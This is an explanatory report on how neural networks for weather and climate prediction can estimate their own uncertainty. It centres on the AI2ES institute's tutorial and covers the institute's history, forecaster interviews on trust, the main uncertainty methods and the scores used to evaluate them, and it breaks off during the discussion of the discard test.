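# Uncertainty estimates for neural networks in environmental science: the work of the AI2ES institute

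## The institute, its idea of trustworthiness and the kinds of uncertainty

Uncertainty quantification means estimating how far each prediction may be wrong. Meteorologists have done this for decades by running a physical model of the atmosphere several times for the same forecast and using the disagreement among the runs as a measure of uncertainty. Neural networks are programs that learn from examples to turn inputs, such as satellite images, into outputs, such as the chance of a thunderstorm. An ordinary network gives one answer per input, with no estimate of how wrong it may be. *Creating and Evaluating Uncertainty Estimates with Neural Networks for Environmental-Science Applications* (Haynes, Lagerquist and colleagues, 2023) is a tutorial on providing those estimates. It came partly out of AI2ES, an institute that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) funded to develop trustworthy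 AI for weather, climate and coastal oceanography.

NSF founded AI2ES in 2020, in the first round of a programme of national AI institutes. Two years later it was still the only one devoted to environmental science, according to *NSF AI institute for research on trustworthy AI* (McGovern, Bostrom and colleagues, 2022). The University of Oklahoma led it, and its director was Amy McGovern, a professor of computer science and meteorology. Seven universities took part, and the grant was roughly $20 million over five years. The researchers worked on hail, tornadoes, winter weather, coastal fog and hurricanes, and on narrower problems. One of their tools predicts when cold water will stun sea turtles off Corpus Christi, Texas, so that the bay can close to boats while rescuers collect the animals.

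In 2025 NSF declined to renew the grant. McGovern told FedScoop, in *An AI weather lab lost NSF funding*, that the decision "destroys AI2ES". NSF gave no specific reason and said that further awards remained possible. The White House budget office's reason, Riddle reported for NPR in *The federal government ends funding for an ambitious AI project*, was that the programme had "wasted taxpayer funds to place climate change hysteria in AI models". A former NSF employee thought it more likely that the agency was preparing for a smaller budget. The institute got one more year, into 2026, to spend what was left of the original money. In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence for Weather*, a set of slides from February, McGovern (2026) still used the title of director and called for a new centre spanning several agencies and sectors.

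### Trust and trustworthiness

The institute's research treats trust as a forecaster's willingness to rely on a tool and bear the consequences if it fails. *AI2ES*, the 2024 overview of the institute by McGovern, Ebert-Uphoff and colleagues, defines trustworthiness as an evaluation, or perception, of whether and to what degree someone or something should be trusted. McGovern and colleagues add that users make this evaluation for a specific situation, often under time pressure and with high stakes. On this view, a developer cannot certify trustworthiness alone, because a model can meet every published standard and still seem untrustworthy to the forecaster using it.

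The thinking behind this came from the institute's risk-communication group, social scientists who study how people understand and act on information about hazards. In August 2022 they brought together 30 researchers from the social, psychological, geophysical and computational sciences. Bostrom, Demuth and colleagues described the result in *Trust and trustworthy artificial intelligence*, including a disagreement that the workshop did not settle. Some researchers hold that trust is well calibrated when it matches a system's trustworthiness as measured against a standard, so people can trust a system too much or too little. Others answer that trust is partly emotional and depends on the situation, and that performance standards alone cannot show whether it is appropriate. Bostrom and colleagues call reconciling the two views a work in progress.

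They also separate trust from confidence. A forecaster may trust a tool in general, because it has done well in a certain kind of weather, and still have little confidence in its prediction for this afternoon. A long record of good performance supports that trust, but to judge this afternoon's prediction the forecaster needs information that changes from case to case, which an uncertainty estimate could provide.

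The institute studied uncertainty quantification alongside several other lines of work, including explainability and robustness. Explainability research tries to identify which parts of the input drove a prediction, and robustness research tries to keep a model reliable when its data are noisy, incomplete or deliberately corrupted. Neither gives a forecaster the likely size of the error in a particular prediction. McGovern and colleagues call uncertainty quantification crucial where lives depend on a decision, and they include in it the problem of presenting the estimates in a form users can use.

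Haynes and colleagues warn that poor uncertainty estimates can do harm, because they can easily raise people's trust in a model without making it more trustworthy. An error bar gives an impression of candour, and users have no quick way to tell an accurate one from one that is much too narrow. Bostrom and colleagues mention some evidence that people trust a forecast more when it comes with information about its uncertainty. This makes the warning more pressing, because trust may rise even when the information is poor. The warning also depends on one side of the dispute about standards, the view that trustworthiness is more than what users perceive. Otherwise, a bad error bar that impressed a user would make the model more trustworthy. Anyone who wants to test an uncertainty estimate against what happened needs the same assumption.

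### What forecasters said in interviews

The institute's main evidence about users comes from interviews with forecasters at the US National Weather Service. For *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*, Cains, Wirz and colleagues interviewed 16 forecasters, each from a different forecast office, between October 2021 and May 2022. The median interview lasted 89 minutes. Each forecaster examined one of two experimental products. Nine saw a neural network that estimates the probabilities that a storm is a supercell, part of a line of storms, or disorganised. Seven saw a random forest, another type of model, that estimates the probability of severe hail. The forecasters first rated the product's trustworthiness from 0 to 10. They then worked through six pieces of information about it while thinking aloud, sorted each piece by whether it raised or lowered their opinion,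 and rated the product again.

First ratings ranged from 2 to 8, and three forecasters declined to give one because they knew too little. Seeing the product's verification, the record of how its past predictions compared with what happened, improved the opinion of 14 of the 16 forecasters, more than any other information did. The other two said it made no difference because they had not been told enough to interpret the statistics. Learning about the modelling technique improved the opinion of 13 forecasters, and learning who had developed the product improved that of 11. In a survey before the interviews, at least half the forecasters had said it was essential to know a tool's verification record and the circumstances in which it fails, both when learning the tool and when using it on shift.

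These results bear on uncertainty only indirectly, because neither the six pieces of information nor the 20 features in the survey included an estimate of a prediction's own uncertainty. Both products did output probabilities, and one forecaster said they loved having them for storm type, since each type brings its own hazards. But the forecasters never saw how far off a probability, such as the chance of hail, might be. The closest evidence is that some of them wanted to check whether the probabilities were reliable, and singled out the reliability diagram, a graph that compares stated probabilities with how often the event followed.

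Wirz, Demuth and colleagues (2024), in *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML and Its Use*, combined these 16 interviews with 13 more about coastal fog, the last of them in July 2023, to learn how forecasters felt about AI in general. In 12 of the 29 interviews, they did not use the term "AI" until the end. Forecasters were tentatively open to such tools. The term did not put them off, and it made some of them more interested. Others cared little how developers had built a product so long as it verified well and helped them do their job. None of the study's four research questions concerned uncertainty.

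The researchers chose interviews to bring out forecasters' reasons, but interviews on this scale cannot show how common each reason is. They showed that forecasters were strongly interested in track records and failure modes. The researchers did not test whether attaching an uncertainty estimate to each prediction would change or improve a forecaster's judgement. Bostrom and colleagues list as open the related question of whether findings about communicating uncertainty in other fields hold for the outputs of AI models.

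### The tutorial and the teaching

The 2023 tutorial is best described as a paper from the Cooperative Institute for Research in the Atmosphere (CIRA) at Colorado State University that AI2ES helped to pay for and then taught from. All five authors were at CIRA, one of them jointly with a federal weather laboratory. The AI2ES grant supported two of them, Marie McGraw and Imme Ebert-Uphoff, while a grant from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration supported all five. CIRA's *Machine Learning (ML) home* lists the tutorial among its own recent papers. AI2ES claimed it too. In their overview, McGovern and colleagues, with Ebert-Uphoff as second author, present it as their example of research on uncertainty.

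The paper comes with four public notebooks that combine explanation with runnable code. Two cover classification, where the answer is a category such as storm or no storm, and two cover regression, where the answer is a quantity such as temperature. The regression notebooks use six artificial datasets so that newcomers can compare methods on problems with known answers.

The institute spent the last day of its four-day summer school in June 2022 on uncertainty. Three of the tutorial's authors spoke that day and a fourth, Katherine Haynes, contributed slides and notebooks, according to the programme in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence for Environmental Science (TAI4ES) Summer School*, by McGovern, Ebert-Uphoff and colleagues. The lectures covered methods, how to check them, and how to explain uncertainty to different audiences. In the afternoons, teams judged ready-made models from the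 point of view of an invented user, such as an emergency manager.

McGovern, Gagne and colleagues (2023) report in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence for Environmental Sciences* that the school drew 677 registrants from 63 countries. They also note that attendance at online schools tends to drop as the week goes on, so the audience on the fourth day may have been much smaller. Participants who answered the outside evaluators' questions often named the lectures on explainability and uncertainty as the most useful. The evaluators found a statistically significant gain in participants' self-reported understanding of trustworthy AI.

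### The predicted distribution

A network learns from pairs of an input *x*, such as a set of satellite readings, and the true outcome *y*. Given a new *x*, an ordinary network returns one value. A network with uncertainty quantification instead returns a predicted distribution, which is a range of possible outcomes with their probabilities. Haynes and colleagues distinguish three forms this distribution can take.

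- **Parameters.** The network outputs the numbers that fix a standard probability curve. For a normal distribution these are the mean and the standard deviation.
- **Percentiles.** The network outputs points on the distribution directly, for instance the value that the outcome has a 90% chance of staying below. A histogram does a similar job. Neither requires an assumption about the shape of the curve.
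- **An ensemble.** The network outputs many separate predictions, which serve as samples from the distribution.

Suppose a network predicts the dewpoint, the temperature at which air becomes saturated with moisture, as a normal distribution with a mean of 10 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C. About 95% of that distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean, so the same forecast can be given as percentiles, with the 2.5th at 6.1 °C and the 97.5th at 13.9 °C. Drawing a hundred random values from the distribution would give an ensemble. One can also compute percentiles from an ensemble, or find the distribution under which its members are most probable. Percentiles are harder to convert. Haynes and colleagues turn them only into the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution, which loses any asymmetry the percentiles captured.

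The width of the predicted distribution, usually its standard deviation, is its spread. Estimates are calibrated when the stated uncertainty matches the errors that occur. If one collects all the cases in which the network gave a spread of 2 °C, the typical error of its mean prediction in those cases should also be about 2 °C. Written as a formula, with μ for the predicted mean and σ for the spread, the condition is

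E[(*y* − μ)² | σ = *s*] = *s*²

for every value *s*: the average squared error among cases with spread *s* equals *s* squared. If the typical error turns out to be 4 °C, the network is overconfident, its distributions too narrow. If it is 1 °C, the network is underconfident. This is a different matter from the calibration of trust, where the thing to be matched is a person's attitude.

Some networks already give each possible category a score between 0 and 1. In *A Gentle Introduction to Creating and Evaluating Uncertainty Estimates with Neural Networks*, a talk on the tutorial, Haynes, Lagerquist and colleagues (2022) caution that this score looks like a probability but is usually not a reliable one.

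### Where the errors come from

The tutorial lists four reasons why a single answer per input is rarely enough. The data are themselves uncertain, so the same input *x* can go with many values of the output *y*. The structure of the model may be wrong for the task. Some inputs may be out-of-regime cases, which lie outside the range of the training data, so the network has to extrapolate. The relation between *x* and *y* may also have changed since training.

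An ideal uncertainty estimate would cover all four kinds. But it can be made only from the data and the model, so Haynes and colleagues ask for less. The spread should reflect the scatter of outcomes in the data, and it should grow when an input is out of regime. If the inputs look familiar but their relationship to the outcome has changed, the change cannot be detected from the training data, and the network may give a small uncertainty and be badly wrong. Haynes and colleagues' first advice is to reduce errors before measuring them, by gathering data from all relevant conditions, checking its quality and improving the model.

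### Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers commonly sort uncertainty into two kinds, aleatory (from the Latin *alea*, a game of dice) and epistemic (from the Greek word for knowledge). The textbook example is a curve fitted to points on a graph. Aleatory uncertainty is high where there are plenty of points but they are so widely scattered that even the best curve misses most of them. Epistemic uncertainty is high where there are so few points that the curve is close to a guess.

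Mathematicians and machine-learning researchers define aleatory and epistemic uncertainty differently. In mathematics, aleatory uncertainty comes from chance in the process that generates the data, such as the chaotic motion of the air, and epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance. Better knowledge can reduce only epistemic uncertainty, so it is also called "reducible" and aleatory uncertainty "irreducible". Machine-learning researchers usually start from a fixed dataset and know nothing about how it arose, so they call all uncertainty in the data aleatory, whether it comes from chance or from something that nobody measured. They call uncertainty epistemic if it comes from the model or from having too few samples. The errors of a faulty instrument are therefore epistemic to a mathematician, who could replace the instrument, but aleatory to a machine-learning researcher, who has only its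 readings.

The conflict does not appear in the textbook picture, where the only problem with the data is random scatter and the only problem with the model is a shortage of points. Real datasets have other problems too. Some machine-learning papers add to the confusion by calling their own version of aleatory uncertainty "irreducible", although it can be reduced. Haynes and colleagues cite a counterexample from the computer scientists Eyke Hüllermeier and Willem Waegeman, in which adding new predictors to a dataset, without adding samples, reduces this uncertainty.

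Take a network that predicts fog from temperature alone. Nights with the same temperature end differently, partly because their humidity differed, and to this network the difference is mere scatter. Now add humidity to the inputs. If *x*₁ is temperature, *x*₂ humidity and *y* the outcome, a standard identity splits the original scatter in two:

Var(*y* | *x*₁) = E[Var(*y* | *x*₁, *x*₂) | *x*₁] + Var(E[*y* | *x*₁, *x*₂] | *x*₁)

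The left side is the variance of the outcome when only temperature is known. The first term on the right is the average variance that remains once humidity is also known, and the second is the part that humidity explains. The second term is itself a variance and cannot be negative, so adding humidity never increases the average remaining variance, and it reduces it whenever humidity carries new information about fog. But the network now has to learn what happens at every combination of temperature and humidity from the same number of nights. Many combinations will have few examples or none, so epistemic uncertainty is likely to rise. In the machine-learning sense, the boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty therefore depends on the dataset. This report uses both terms in that sense from here on.

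The distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty is hard to define precisely, but it helps developers decide where to put their effort. If aleatory uncertainty is high, Haynes and colleagues advise making each sample more informative, with extra predictors or better measurements. If it is low and epistemic uncertainty is high, the remedy is a better model structure or more samples, especially from conditions that the training data missed. The distinction is less useful to a forecaster deciding whether to issue a warning, who needs the total uncertainty.

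Epistemic uncertainty is harder to measure than aleatory uncertainty. Many methods capture only the aleatory part, and the usual quality checks evaluate total uncertainty. Those checks can reveal errors on out-of-regime cases only if the test data contain such cases. In the 2022 talk, Haynes and colleagues said they had not yet worked out how to choose a test set with enough of them.

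## Methods that make a neural network report its uncertainty

Training a network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to make a measure of error called the loss as small as possible. An ordinary regression network has one output for each quantity it predicts, and its loss is often the mean squared error. Klotz, Kratzert and colleagues (2022) note in *Uncertainty estimation with deep learning for rainfall–runoff modeling* that minimising the mean squared error is equivalent to fitting a normal distribution whose width is the same for every input, which assumes that all predictions are equally uncertain.

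Haynes and colleagues describe six ways to estimate an uncertainty that varies from case to case. Parametric methods, percentile methods and single-network ensembles change what one network outputs and the loss that trains it. They capture only aleatory uncertainty, the scatter in the data. Sets of independently trained networks, Monte Carlo dropout and Bayesian neural networks make predictions with many different sets of weights and measure how much the predictions differ. With an ordinary loss, these three methods capture only epistemic uncertainty.

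### Parameters of a distribution

In a parametric method, the developer chooses a family of probability curves, and for each case the network outputs the parameters of one of them, such as the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of a normal distribution. The usual loss is the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the predicted curve gives to the true outcome *y*:

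L = ln σ + (*y* − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ ln(2π)

If the predicted mean is wrong by 4, a standard deviation (σ) of 1 gives a loss of about 8.9, because the outcome lies far out in the tail of a narrow curve. A σ of 16 gives about 3.7, because the curve is spread thinly over many values that did not occur. A σ of 4 gives about 2.8, the lowest loss possible for an error of that size. Over many similar cases, the best σ² is the average squared error, which is the condition for calibrated estimates. The network learns the variance from the loss, without being given the correct σ for each case as an "uncertainty label", as Kendall and Gal noted in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017).

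Training can be unstable, however. Brettin and Zanna (2026) write in *Estimation of temperature and precipitation uncertainties using quantile neural networks* that the adjustments made during training are typically more sensitive to the predicted standard deviation than to the mean. A common remedy is to fix the standard deviation at first, while the network learns the mean. Developers can also replace the likelihood with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), explained below, which has exact formulas for many standard distributions. Haynes and colleagues report that studies comparing the two losses mostly favour the CRPS.

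A normal curve is symmetric, so it fits badly where large errors are more likely in one direction. In *Adding Uncertainty to Neural Network Regression Tasks in the Geosciences*, a note partly funded by AI2ES, Barnes, Barnes and Gordillo (2021) suggested a more flexible distribution, the sinh-arcsinh-normal (SHASH). The network outputs its location, scale, skewness and tailweight. SHASH is the normal distribution when skewness is 0 and tailweight is 1. Other values make the curve lean to one side or give it heavier or lighter tails. They described the parametric approach as standard in computer science but little known among geoscientists.

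Scale and tailweight must be positive, but the raw output of a network can be any number. Barnes and colleagues therefore have the network output the logarithms of these two parameters, and the loss function takes their exponentials. For example, a raw output of −2 becomes a scale of about 0.14. The loss is again the negative log-likelihood, but with the SHASH density instead of the normal density.

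They tested the method on artificial climate data, using a network to predict a number from a map of sea-surface temperatures. They added skewed noise to the cases with positive values. The network correctly gave those cases wider distributions, most of them skewed in the right direction. Its 80% intervals contained the true value in 73% of test cases, so it was slightly overconfident. In a separate artificial problem, Haynes and colleagues found that normal and SHASH networks did about equally well where the scatter was roughly symmetric, but that SHASH did clearly better where it was strongly skewed.

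Barnes and colleagues show that a histogram of all the outcomes is not a reliable guide for choosing the distribution, because the network has to describe the outcomes for a given input and the histogram mixes the outcomes for all inputs. In one of their artificial datasets, *y* follows a normal distribution around 2*x* + 1 at every *x*, with a standard deviation of 0.45 + 0.30 cos(3π*x*). The scatter is smallest near *x* = 1/3 and *x* = 1, so outcomes pile up around two values, and the overall histogram has two peaks and a long left tail. Someone who saw only the histogram would reject the normal distribution, even though it is the correct choice for this dataset.

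Barnes and colleagues advise choosing a distribution by first considering the values the outcome can take. A lognormal or gamma distribution suits a quantity that is always positive, a beta distribution suits a proportion, and wind direction needs a distribution that wraps around the circle. Brettin and Zanna point out that SHASH may describe rainfall poorly because it has no lower limit. It also can't easily represent two separate clusters of outcomes. Klotz and colleagues use mixture density networks for such cases. These networks output the parameters of several simple curves and the weight of each in a combined distribution.

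### Percentiles

Percentile methods do not require choosing a curve for the predicted distribution. One of them, quantized softmax, divides the possible outcomes into bins and treats each bin as a category. For radar reflectivity, a measure of the signal that rain or hail returns, the bins could be below 0, 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and so on, with a last bin for 75 and above. The softmax function turns the network's raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, which form a histogram of the predicted distribution. The histogram can have any shape, but the width of the bins limits its detail.

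Quantile regression predicts chosen percentiles directly. For a level *q* between 0 and 1, with ŷ for the predicted percentile, the loss is

L = *q* (*y* − ŷ) if *y* > ŷ, and (1 − *q*)(ŷ − *y*) otherwise.

For the 90th percentile, *q* is 0.9. A prediction that is 10 too low has a loss of 9, and one that is 10 too high has a loss of 1, so training pushes the prediction upwards. Raising ŷ by one small unit reduces the loss by 0.9 units for every outcome above it and adds 0.1 for every outcome below. These changes cancel when nine times as many outcomes lie below ŷ as above it, so training stops at the 90th percentile. At *q* = 0.5, errors of the same size in either direction have the same loss, and the prediction is the median.

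Describing a whole distribution requires several percentiles, and this loss does not keep them in order. A network might put the 25th percentile of rainfall at 30 mm and the 75th at 20 mm, although the 75th percentile cannot be lower than the 25th. This error, called quantile crossing, can happen whether developers train a separate network for each percentile or a single network that outputs them all. One earlier remedy was to average the predictions of ten networks, which removed every crossing from the dataset on which it was tested but does not guarantee the correct order.

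Haynes and colleagues build the order into the network. It predicts the lowest percentile freely, then obtains each higher one by adding a step to the one before:

ŷ*ᵢ* = ŷ*ᵢ*₋₁ + max(0, Δ*ᵢ*)

Here Δ*ᵢ* is a raw output that may be negative, and the maximum replaces negative values with zero. If the lowest percentile is 5 and the raw outputs are 3, −2 and 4, the percentiles are 5, 8, 8 and 12. Neighbouring percentiles can be equal, but a higher percentile cannot fall below a lower one. When the outcome is an event and the percentiles describe its probability, another function maps them to the range from 0 to 1 without changing their order.

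Brettin and Zanna discourage crossing through the loss instead. Their network outputs all the percentiles directly, and the loss gains a penalty proportional to

Σ*ⱼ* max(0, ŷ*ⱼ* − ŷ*ⱼ*₊₁)

which is zero when the percentiles are in order and grows with the size of any crossing. In one artificial dataset, this cut the average share of cases with a crossing from more than 25% to less than 3%. It did not eliminate crossings. Networks that add positive steps never crossed, but their percentiles tended to be less accurate in all three of the artificial datasets. Brettin and Zanna suspect that long sums of steps make training unstable. They did not test exactly the tutorial's version, because their steps came from a smooth function that is always above zero, so the loss of accuracy may not carry over. An application that cannot tolerate a single impossible distribution still needs the built-in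 order or a correction afterwards.

Quantile regression also does not describe the shape of the distribution beyond the outermost percentiles it estimates. If the highest is the 95th, it does not show how the worst 5% of outcomes are distributed.

### An ensemble from one network

A single network can also output a whole ensemble, with one output for each member. Under the mean squared error, every member would learn the same thing, the average outcome. The network therefore needs a loss that compares the whole ensemble with what happened, and the usual choice is the CRPS. Let *F*(*z*) be the predicted probability that the outcome is at most *z*. Let *H*(*z* − *y*) be a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the true outcome *y*. Then

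CRPS(*F*, *y*) = ∫ [*F*(*z*) − *H*(*z* − *y*)]² d*z*

with the integral taken over all values of *z*. The score is zero only if the network puts all its probability on what happened. For a single forecast with no spread, it equals the absolute error. For an ensemble of *N* members ŷ₁, …, ŷ*_N*, the integral becomes

CRPS = (1/*N*) Σ*ᵢ* |*y* − ŷ*ᵢ*| − (1/(2*N*²)) Σ*ᵢ* Σ*ⱼ* |ŷ*ᵢ* − ŷ*ⱼ*|

The first term is the average absolute error of the members. The second subtracts half the average distance between pairs of members, so disagreement lowers the loss unless it raises the members' errors too much.

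Suppose the outcome for a certain input is either 2 or 6, with equal chances. An ensemble with members at 2 and 6 has an average absolute error of 2 whichever happens, and subtracting the spread term of 1 gives a CRPS of 1. A single forecast of 4 is also wrong by 2 each time but has no spread to subtract, so its CRPS is 2. The ensemble that shows both possibilities therefore scores better than a forecast between them that is never correct. Haynes and colleagues demonstrate this with artificial data in which the outcome is either zero or a value that grows with the input. A network trained on absolute error predicted values in between, while the CRPS-trained members covered both groups, although their average was still a poor forecast.

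The first term of the ensemble formula is the average of the members' separate errors, but Haynes and colleagues mistakenly describe it as the error "of the mean prediction". The formula itself is right. With members at 2 and 6 and an outcome of 4, it gives the correct score of 1. The mean prediction has no error in this case, so using its error as the first term would give a score of −1, although the integral can never be negative.

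The formula needs a correction when the members are random draws from a wider distribution, as they are when a network gives a different answer on each run. The double sum includes each member's comparison with itself, and those zeros make the spread look too small. Dividing by *N*(*N* − 1) instead of *N*² removes the bias. *U-Cast* (Rühling Cachay, Watson-Parris and Yu, 2026) trains a global weather model this way with only two members at a time. However, if one of two members is exactly right, the corrected score is 0 no matter how wrong the other is. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024), from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, introduced an "almost fair" version that avoids this flaw and still removes most of the bias.

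A single-network ensemble can in principle match a distribution of any shape. The number of pairs of members in the loss grows with the square of the ensemble size, from 100 for 10 members to 3,600 for 60. Like the parametric and percentile methods, the method has one fixed set of weights, and nothing in its training makes the spread grow for an out-of-regime case.

### Several independently trained networks

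The simplest way to vary the weights is to train the same network several times from different random starting values. The trained networks should make similar predictions where training data are plentiful and differ more where data are missing, because their predictions there depend more on the starting values. Disagreement can therefore reveal an out-of-regime case.

With an ordinary loss, each network learns only the average outcome. In the example with outcomes of 2 and 6, all of them would predict about 4, and their close agreement would not show how much the outcomes vary. Haynes and colleagues add that such sets of networks often give poor uncertainty estimates, because nothing in the training makes the amount of disagreement match the errors. Training ten networks also takes about ten times as much computing as training one.

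Both kinds of uncertainty are available if each network outputs a distribution. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed this in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016). They trained each network with a proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is best when the predicted distribution is the true one. If network *k* of *K* predicts a mean μ*ₖ* and a standard deviation σ*ₖ*, the variance of the combined distribution is

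σ² = (1/*K*) Σ*ₖ* σ*ₖ*² + (1/*K*) Σ*ₖ* (μ*ₖ* − μ̄)²

where μ̄ is the average of the means. The first term estimates the aleatory part and the second the epistemic part. Suppose three networks each predict the dewpoint with a standard deviation of 2 °C. If their means are 9, 10 and 11 °C, the combined standard deviation is about 2.2 °C. If an unfamiliar input pulls the means apart to 4, 10 and 16 °C, it rises to about 5.3 °C.

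### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a way to stop networks from memorising their training data. At each training step, the software switches off some neurons at random, so that the rest cannot rely on them. Normally all the neurons are on when the network makes predictions. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) argued that dropout can also be used to estimate uncertainty. The user leaves dropout on during prediction, runs the network many times on the same input, and takes the mean and spread of the results. Gal and Ghahramani interpret this as approximate Bayesian inference, in which the different runs stand for different plausible models.

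The method needs almost no new code, which explains much of its popularity. But with an ordinary loss it tends to be overconfident. For one case, let *m* be the average prediction over all the random selections of neurons. The expected squared error is then

E[(*y* − ŷ)²] = (*y* − *m*)² + Var(ŷ)

so any variation between runs adds to the loss. Training moves every thinned version of the network towards the average outcome and reduces the differences between them. In the example with outcomes of 2 and 6, a well-trained network would return values near 4 on every run. Its spread would be close to zero, while the outcomes have a standard deviation of 2. The remaining variation reflects the dropout rate and the weights, and nothing has matched it to the scatter in the data.

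Rühling Cachay and colleagues argue that the loss function is at fault, not dropout. They first train their weather model on absolute error, then briefly on the CRPS, with a different random selection of neurons for each ensemble member. Because useful differences between members lower the CRPS, the network learns to turn this random selection into a suitable spread. The ensemble remains slightly overconfident, which they attribute to the many weights its members share. Raising the dropout rate did not fix this, and the lowest rate they tried, 5%, gave the best calibration.

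It is less clear whether dropout captures epistemic uncertainty well. Haynes and colleagues wrote in 2023 that it does so for out-of-regime cases. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik tested this in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* (2025), using simple curves with a gap in the training data. A Bayesian neural network and a Gaussian process, a statistical model that bases its uncertainty on the distance from known points, both became less certain inside the gap, but the spread from dropout stayed nearly constant. It widened there only when they combined dropout networks trained from different random starts. They used small networks on toy problems, and they call for more experiments before anyone rejects the method. Still, their results are a good reason not to assume that dropout will show more uncertainty in unfamiliar weather.

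### Bayesian neural networks

A Bayesian neural network replaces each weight with a probability distribution. Training starts from a prior, an assumption about which weights are plausible, and updates it with the data. If *D* is the training data and *w* stands for all the weights, the predicted distribution is

*p*(*y* | *x*, *D*) = ∫ *p*(*y* | *x*, *w*) *p*(*w* | *D*) d*w*

A Bayesian neural network averages the predictions of all possible networks, each weighted by how plausible it is given the data. Nobody can compute this average exactly for a network of useful size, so the software approximates the distribution of the network's weights, draws a limited number of sets of weights from it and makes a prediction with each.

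If each weight in a Bayesian neural network has a normal distribution, the network must learn a mean and a standard deviation for every weight. Haynes and colleagues warn that training takes a lot of computation and often fails for lack of memory, and they did not include Bayesian networks in their case studies. Barnes and colleagues consider such methods powerful but typically suited to problems where a prior is already available. As with dropout, an ordinary loss leaves out aleatory uncertainty, which the network can capture by outputting a distribution.

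### Combinations and costs

Any method that varies the weights can be combined with one that outputs a distribution. For instance, Klotz and colleagues added dropout to their mixture density networks to see how much the predicted distributions varied. They note that Gal and Ghahramani's theoretical interpretation no longer strictly applies to this combination, although the variation is still informative.

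Some methods add computing during training and others during forecasting. Parametric and percentile methods add a few outputs and almost no computing. Dropout with an ordinary loss takes little computing to train but needs many runs for each forecast. Training a random network on the CRPS needs at least two runs per step. In *Scalable Uncertainty Quantification for Extreme Weather Forecasting via Empirical Neural Tangent Kernels*, Miñoza, Laylo and Ibañez (2026) consider training several copies of a weather model with billions of parameters from scratch to require too much computing to be practical. Rühling Cachay and colleagues reduced the computing needed by training one model on absolute error and repeating only the short CRPS stage four times, which raised the total training time from 8.2 to 11.8 days on a single H200 graphics processor. The four models share a starting point, so they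 are less independent than networks trained separately.

| Method | What the network gives | Usual loss | Uncertainty captured | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric | Parameters of a chosen curve | Negative log-likelihood or CRPS | Aleatory | The curve may have the wrong shape |
| Percentiles | Bin probabilities or percentiles | Classification or quantile loss | Aleatory | Coarse bins, or percentiles that cross |
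| Single-network ensemble | One output per member | CRPS | Aleatory | Many pairs to compare in a large ensemble |
| Several networks | One prediction per network | Ordinary loss | Epistemic | Training cost multiplies |
| Monte Carlo dropout | A different prediction on each run | Ordinary loss | Epistemic, with doubts | Overconfident, and needs many runs |
| Bayesian neural network | A prediction for each draw of the weights | Ordinary loss plus a prior | Epistemic | Complex, with heavy use of memory |

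## How to test whether an uncertainty estimate is good

A network predicts a distribution for each case, but only one outcome occurs. If it predicts a dewpoint of 10 °C with a spread of 2 °C and the true value is 13 °C, the estimate may still have been right. A test therefore has to pool many cases. Haynes and colleagues recommend four graphics and eight scores for this. Six scores summarise the graphics, and the other two, the CRPS and the ignorance score, compare the whole predicted distribution with what happened.

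### The central prediction

The attributes diagram evaluates only the mean of the predicted distribution, not its spread. Haynes and colleagues include it because a network with poor mean predictions is likely to have poor uncertainty estimates too, and because even good uncertainty estimates are of little use when the mean predictions are poor.

For yes/no events, uncertainty estimates can be tested with a reliability diagram that has extra reference lines. It plots the stated probability on the horizontal axis and how often the event occurred on the vertical axis, so the two match along the diagonal. Suppose a network gave a group of storms tornado probabilities of 10% to 20%, and 40% of them produced a tornado. Their point lies well above the diagonal because the probabilities were too low. A horizontal line marks the overall frequency of the event. If the network's curve follows that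 line, the event is equally common whatever the network predicts.

For a quantity such as temperature, the axes show the predicted value and the average observed value. The matching score compares the network's mean squared error (MSE) with the error from always predicting the long-term average:

MSE skill score = 1 − MSE / MSE of the long-term average

A perfect network scores 1, and a network no better than the average scores 0. For yes/no events, the Brier score (the mean squared error of the probabilities) replaces the MSE.

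### Does the spread match the error?

The spread–skill plot sorts cases into bins by their spread. For each bin, it shows the average spread (SD) on the horizontal axis and the root-mean-square error (RMSE) of the mean predictions on the vertical axis. A calibrated network follows the diagonal. Points above the diagonal are overconfident, because the errors are larger than the spread, and points below it are underconfident. Two scores summarise the plot:

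spread–skill ratio = SD / RMSE, over all cases

spread–skill reliability = Σ*ₖ* (*Nₖ*/*N*) |RMSE*ₖ* − SD*ₖ*|

Here *Nₖ* is the number of cases in bin *k* and *N* is the total. The ideal ratio is 1 and the ideal reliability is 0.

The reliability score can detect mismatches between spread and error that the ratio misses. Suppose network A has a spread of 1 in half its cases and 3 in the other half, and its typical error matches its spread in each half. Network B has the same spreads, but its typical error is 3 where the spread is 1, and 1 where the spread is 3. Both have an average spread of 2 and an overall RMSE of about 2.24, so both have a ratio of 0.89. The reliability score is 0 for A and 2 for B.

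Network A is perfectly calibrated, but its ratio is below 1 because the RMSE gives extra weight to large errors, while a plain average of the spreads weights them all equally. Averaging the variances and then taking the square root would remove the discrepancy.

### Does the spread identify the bad predictions?

For the discard test, one removes the most uncertain cases in steps, for example 10% at a time, and recalculates the error of the rest. If the uncertainty estimates are useful, the error should fall at every step. With ε*ᵢ* for the error at step *i* and *n* for the number of discard levels, the two summary scores are

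monotonicity fraction = the share of steps at which ε*ᵢ* ≥ ε*ᵢ*₊₁

discard improvement = (1/(*n* − 1)) Σ*ᵢ* (ε*ᵢ* − ε*ᵢ*₊₁)

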